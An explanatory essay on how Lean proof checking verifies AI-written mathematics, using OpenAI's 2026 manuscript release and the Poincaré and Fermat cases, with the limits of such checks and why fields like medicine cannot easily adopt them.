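In mathematics, a program can check the steps of a proof, which is the part of the review that takes experts longest. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Readers can run it on their own computers, so they don't need to trust the author's honesty, credentials or care.

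On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on its construction. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean would have rejected a proof that relied on the wrong sign.

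About 400 of the manuscripts had no code. If a referee needed 40 hours for each, which is only a guess, reading them once would take about nine years of full-time work. AI has also made it much easier to produce the code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Taylor used AI to verify his own papers. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) gives instructions meant to work for most self-contained papers under 150 pages.

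### What people still have to judge

A checked proof establishes the statement in the code, and somebody has to make sure that this is the statement in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but the kernel will reject any attempted proof. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The statement would be true for that reason alone, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

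Of 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think Lean had verified more than the corollary.

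A more recent case shows how much the exact statement matters. Six OpenAI papers dated December 4, 2026, address the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a certain kind of space must be an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which that proof doesn't establish.

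An expert can usually compare the code with the paper easily when the theorem is short, but some statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state it are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made it fail.

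Someone also has to run the checker. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean also accepts added axioms without proof, so readers need to check for them, and Lean can list them. The kernel can contain mistakes too. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that could have let it accept a false result. Mathematicians can reduce that risk by running the proof through checkers written by other people.

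A proof checker cannot establish whether a theorem is worth knowing. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Other people still have to understand the results, connect them with existing work and decide which ones to build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI-written proofs but oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think a badly organised effort would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

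### Why few other fields can copy this

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, but the report of a medical trial doesn't, because the evidence came from examining patients. The review for pediatricians gave a wrong figure for LEAP's risk reduction, which a program could have caught, since the right one takes only a subtraction. A program could also rerun the trial's statistics on the public data. But it can't tell whether a child had severe eczema, or whether a parent who reported feeding a child peanut had done so. To check the parents' reports, someone had to collect dust from the children's beds.

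Medicine also lacks a fixed language for its claims. Mathematicians can define a group so that every reader means the same thing by it, but doctors have to decide where moderate eczema ends and severe eczema begins, and how much a family's wishes should count. In history and law, people often disagree about the meaning of the words a formal statement would have to define.

Software comes closest to mathematics, because programmers can prove that a program meets a written specification, though they still have to judge whether the specification describes what users need. Other fields can use more limited mechanical checks. A journal can confirm that every cited paper exists, and a hospital can use software to compare each dose in an AI answer with an approved table. Such checks would leave reviewers more time for questions that need human judgment, such as whether a dose suits a particular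 patient.
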